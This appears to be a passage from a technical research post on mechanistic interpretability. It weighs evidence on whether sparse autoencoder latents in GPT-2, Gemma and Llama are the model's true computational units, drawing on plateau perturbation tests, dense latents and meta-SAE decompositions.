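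An SAE can represent a curve with a small group of latents that act as coordinates for the whole curve, or with latents that each cover their own short stretch. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs on Llama and found something in between, with many latents covering overlapping stretches of different sizes. They call this dilution. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives the example of temperature, where one latent responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat. Both latents are interpretable, but neither represents temperature as a whole.

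A simple case shows why this would be a problem for synthetic activations. Suppose the model represents something as a point on a circle of radius 1, and two perpendicular latents cover a quarter of it. Their strengths then have to satisfy

z₁² + z₂² = 1

Two latents with strengths of 0.6 and 0.8 give a point on the circle. If both strengths are 0.8, the point is 1.13 from the centre and therefore off the circle, even though 0.8 is a normal strength for each latent. Choosing the right latents is not enough if only some combinations of their strengths are valid.

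Cosine similarity may also be the wrong way to find latents that belong together. Bhalla and colleagues took three latents from each of three curves, for colours, days and temperature, and tried to recover the groups. Measures based on which latents are active together separated the groups most clearly, while cosine similarity failed. The test used only nine latents, but the result makes sense because latents that serve as coordinates for a curve can be perpendicular to each other. The synthetic-structured recipe matches cosine similarities but not co-occurrence, so it may be reproducing the less useful relation.

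This suggests a hypothesis for why the plateaus are missing. Later layers learned to handle the activations that real text produces. If many of those lie along curves, the layers may correct small errors only near the curves. A synthetic activation with incompatible latents or strengths would fall outside these regions and have no proper plateau, while a reconstruction would stay close enough to keep one. Bhalla and colleagues did not measure plateaus, and their results from layer 19 of Llama may not apply to layer 1 of GPT-2. One could test the hypothesis by replacing whole clusters of co-occurring latents, keeping the strengths within each cluster realistic, and checking whether the plateaus return.

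## Are SAE latents the units the model computes with?

If synthetic activations fail because of how their latents combine, it is still unclear whether latents are the units GPT-2 computes with. People often confuse that claim with two others, that people can read the latents and that the latents affect the model's output. Both can be true of a latent that isn't one of the model's own units.

### Readable and influential directions

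Readability proves little because, as Heap and colleagues found, latents from transformers with random weights often score about as well as those from trained ones. One possible reason is that text is already sparse. Suppose a token enters the model as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary D, with strengths z, so that x = Dz. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W produces

Wx = (WD)z

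The directions have changed but the strengths are the same, so an SAE could still find latents active on the same words as before. Heap and colleagues also ran a control that gave a trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared. This removed the structure of the text from the input, and descriptions of the latents then predicted their activity about as well as chance. Heap and colleagues conclude only that good scores can't show that SAEs succeed on trained models, not that SAEs fail on them.

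Influence on the output doesn't show that a latent is a unit the model computes with, either. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gave Gemma-2-9B the prompt "The other day I met someone who" and shifted its activations along a direction for poverty, a direction for femininity, and their sum. With the sum, the model wrote about a homeless woman. The combined direction is interpretable and steers the model, but the experimenters made it by adding the other two. An SAE latent could be a similar mixture. Lee and Heimersheim also found that latents from sparser SAEs affect GPT-2's output more, which would be odd if all the SAEs had found the same units.

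### Why shuffling latents can't settle the question

True units could also fail the test that the bag of latents failed. Even if the LASR Labs team had a complete list of GPT-2's real features, shuffling them would produce combinations that never occur in text, and training gave GPT-2 no reason to handle those well. Similarly, words are units of English, even though most random strings of words are not sentences. The failed test counts against the bag hypothesis, but latents could still be units that only work in certain combinations.

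Passing the test would not have settled the question either. An SAE that was just a lookup table, with a separate latent for every activation in its training text, would pass perfectly. It would need only one latent at a time, and each latent would give a real activation with a real plateau around it. To interpret a pass or a failure, we would need to know how a set of true features performs under the same recipes, and nobody has such a set for GPT-2.

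Lawrence Chan, a co-author of the theoretical work behind the perturbation test, raised a related objection to Heimersheim and Mendel's original results. Chan argued that plateaus should appear in any model that behaves correctly on ordinary text and stores information along directions that later layers read. Many slightly different inputs call for the same answer. For example, changing the worked examples before an exam question moves the activations a little but leaves the correct answer the same. To get such questions right, a model must give similar outputs throughout a small region around a real activation. It doesn't need to be as consistent around activations that text never produces.

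Chan gave a similar explanation of sensitive directions, which also doesn't require superposition. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any direction that later layers read, so a small random shift barely changes what they read compared with a shift along one of those directions.

Stefan Heimersheim agreed that the results don't distinguish models with superposition from models without it, but replied that correct behaviour only gives us a reason to expect plateaus and doesn't explain how the model produces them. Heimersheim had tested whether they simply arise when the model converts its last activation into predictions. Shifting activations at the twelfth layer instead of the second made the difference between real and random directions disappear, so something in the layers between must suppress small changes. Heimersheim called this error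 correction in a broad sense and suggested it could be as simple as neurons that respond only when their input passes a threshold. The later finding that freezing the MLPs removes plateaus fits this reply.

Chan and Heimersheim can both be right, since Chan describes why a model would have plateaus and Heimersheim asks how it produces them. But if Chan is right, the missing plateaus around synthetic activations are weak evidence about latents, because any activation unlike those produced by text could lack a plateau, even one made of true features.

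### Shifting along one latent at a time

Researchers can avoid this problem by starting from a real activation and shifting it along a single direction. A preliminary study from March 2026 did this in Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B, comparing SAE latents with "contrastive directions". The English-to-Mandarin direction, for example, is the average activation over thirty Mandarin prompts minus the average over thirty matched English prompts. The study also used similar directions from Python to Haskell and from male to female.

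They then took ten new prompts, rotated the last token's activation at an early layer, and measured the change near the end of the model. For each prompt, they tried the contrastive direction, ten of the prompt's most active latents, and random directions. The random directions were differences between the activations of unrelated prompts, so they followed the ways activations normally vary.

Contrastive directions broke the plateau at much smaller angles than random ones. In most cases, SAE latents behaved like the random directions. This held when the researchers chose latents at random or chose ones that were active on the opposite kind of text. It also held with other measures of downstream change and, in Gemma, with a later starting layer. In Qwen, the response to the Mandarin direction and its effect on the writing both peaked at roughly 20 degrees, where about 80% of the output was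 in Mandarin.

The researchers count this as evidence against SAEs finding a model's true features, and they cite Lee and Heimersheim, as well as Giglemiani and colleagues, as agreeing. But the work by Giglemiani and colleagues doesn't clearly support that conclusion. They tested combinations of latents, not single ones, and in their main test GPT-2 reacted sooner to those combinations than to random points.

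I would also expect a change of language to have a large effect whatever the model's units are.

It changes the script, the vocabulary and nearly every likely next token, so the contrastive direction may combine several features that all affect the prediction. A latent for a narrow concept could be a unit the model computes with and still have little effect on the output. The March test therefore shows that SAE latents are not especially influential directions, which is a weaker conclusion than the researchers draw.

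### Pure directions and mixtures

In June 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim published a test of whether a pure direction breaks the plateau sooner than a mixture of two, after adjusting for how influential each direction is. The error-correction theory predicts that the pure direction will break it sooner if the pure directions are features.

They took two directions, made them perpendicular, and found the angle at which a rotation along each one pushed the downstream change past a threshold. They then did the same for mixtures. Let s₁ and s₂ be the sines of the breaking angles for the pure directions, and let s be the sine for a mixture that points at an angle φ between them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the exponent p in

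(s cos φ / s₁)ᵖ + (s sin φ / s₂)ᵖ = 1

If p is 2, only the overall size of the adjusted shift matters, whether it is along a pure direction or a mixture. If p is above 2, a mixture has to go further than a pure direction to reach the threshold. As p approaches infinity, each direction's threshold becomes independent of the others.

For an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, φ is 45 degrees and s₁ = s₂. The equation then gives

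s / s₁ = 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

At p = 2.28, the average for SAE latents, this is 1.04, so the mixture must go about 4% further than a pure latent. If the thresholds were fully independent, it would have to go 41% further. The table applies the same formula to the averages that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured in Gemma-2-9B.

| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% interval | Extra distance for an even mixture |
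|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6.2% |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4.3% |
| Optimised for downstream change | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3.3% |
| Differences between unrelated activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 0.8% |
| Main axes of variation in activations | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 0.5% |

The exponent matters to the theory because a model with p = 2 cannot favour more directions than it has dimensions. Suppose the response to a shift v depends on the sum of wᵢ(fᵢ·v)² over all features, where fᵢ is a feature's direction and wᵢ its weight. That sum equals vᵀAv for one square matrix A, which has only as many independent axes as the activation has dimensions. Superposition requires more features than dimensions, so the response must take another form.

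This also goes a little beyond Chan's explanation. If later layers responded linearly and only to certain directions, the squared response would be vᵀAv, and p would be 2. A higher p requires a nonlinearity, such as a threshold, but thresholds can exist without superposition.

The March and June results for SAE latents are compatible. The June test uses each latent's own breaking angle as the scale, so latents can break the plateau sooner than their mixtures do even if they need as large a shift as random directions. The model seems to respond slightly differently to latents than to mixtures of them.

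Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that exponents are low because the directions they tested only approximate the true features. They checked this in a small artificial network whose features they knew. True features gave exponents of 3 to 3.4, and directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them gave 2.3 to 2.6. By that standard, SAE latents could be rough approximations of real features. But the artificial network has two layers and an unusual activation function, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim put little weight on the exact values it produced.

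The evidence on latents is also limited. The contrastive result held in six models, but the SAE result comes from 33 highly active latents, about 0.2% of the SAE's dictionary, at one layer of one model. A high exponent p also does not prove that a direction is a feature. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for the directions with the highest p, they found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They now think that p above 2 is necessary but not sufficient for a direction to be a feature.

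### Latents that are active much of the time

Highly active latents may not be typical of the dictionary. SAEs are supposed to find features that are rarely active, yet some latents, called dense latents, are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. Many researchers suspected that these were by-products of training, but *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) argues that at least some of them reflect real features of the model.

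In their first test, they removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations at one layer of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. Removing the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect, so the dense latents depend on something specific in the model's activations.

Some dense latents also have identifiable functions. One pair closely tracks how uncertain Gemma's next-token predictions are. When Sun and colleagues removed the information along that pair's direction, the uncertainty changed. This change was much smaller when they froze the scaling factor in the model's normalisation step, which suggests that the model uses this direction to adjust its confidence through normalisation. These results are better evidence of a role in the computation than a readable description of the latents,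 because they identify part of the mechanism.

Other dense latents don't seem to have a fixed meaning. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such pairs and had a language model judge which of the two topics the result resembled. For the pairs that worked best, the judge was unsure in 2–5% of cases when given examples from the same text, but in 53–80% when given examples from other texts. If these latents are units, they work like slots that hold whatever the current text is about. Moving one into an unrelated activation, as the LASR Labs recipes do, could remove the context that gave it meaning.

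Dense latents also tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, in GPT-2 as well as Gemma. A latent's strength can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to cover both directions along a line. Such a pair may therefore represent a single feature in the model. The synthetic-baseline recipe chooses latents by frequency, so it could activate both members of a pair at once, and they would partly cancel out.

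Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents they found. They also warn that an SAE may identify the right subspace but divide it along the wrong axes. If two dense features are often active together, the SAE can replace them with two blends of them without making the reconstruction worse. Removing the whole subspace would have the same effect whether or not the individual latents matched the model's features.

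### Complete, indivisible and unique units

Deciding where one unit ends and another begins is also a problem for ordinary latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) say that a definitive list of units would have to be complete, indivisible and unique.

To test completeness, they compared SAEs of different sizes trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and checked whether the reconstruction improved. Some latents duplicated information the smaller SAE already had, and adding them made the reconstruction worse. Others improved it, so the smaller SAE had been missing something. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close match in an SAE half its size. One of these was a latent for the phrase "make sure".

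A larger dictionary is more complete, but its latents may be less basic. Suppose a model represents colour and shape separately, and an SAE has one latent for "blue" and one for "square", with perpendicular directions. A blue square activates both at strength 1, for a total strength of 2. A single "blue square" latent pointing halfway between them could produce the same vector with a strength of √2. The training penalty is proportional to total strength, so it favours the combined latent if the dictionary has room for it, even though the model uses two features.

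Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the latent directions of the first. It had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to rebuild each of 49,152 latents. A latent for Albert Einstein split into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the correct latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

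This shows that many latents resemble sums of simpler ones, but not that GPT-2 computes with the simpler ones. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. A model could also have a dedicated Einstein feature whose direction is close to those for science and Germany because the concepts are related. Distinguishing these cases would require testing whether later layers respond to the Einstein direction as a whole or to its parts. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's measurements with mixtures are closer to such a test.

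Even SAEs with the same dictionary size may not learn the same latents. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs that differ only in their random starting point. With limited training, reconstruction could appear to have stopped improving while the directions in two SAEs matched barely better than those in random dictionaries. Longer training made the directions match more closely, but agreement on when latents were active and what they did lagged behind.

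Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a definitive set of units exists, and they recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. The LASR Labs team shuffled latents from a single dictionary of 24,576 latents. A smaller dictionary would have had broader latents, and a larger one would have fixed more combinations inside single latents, so the bag of latents might have failed by a different margin even with the same GPT-2.
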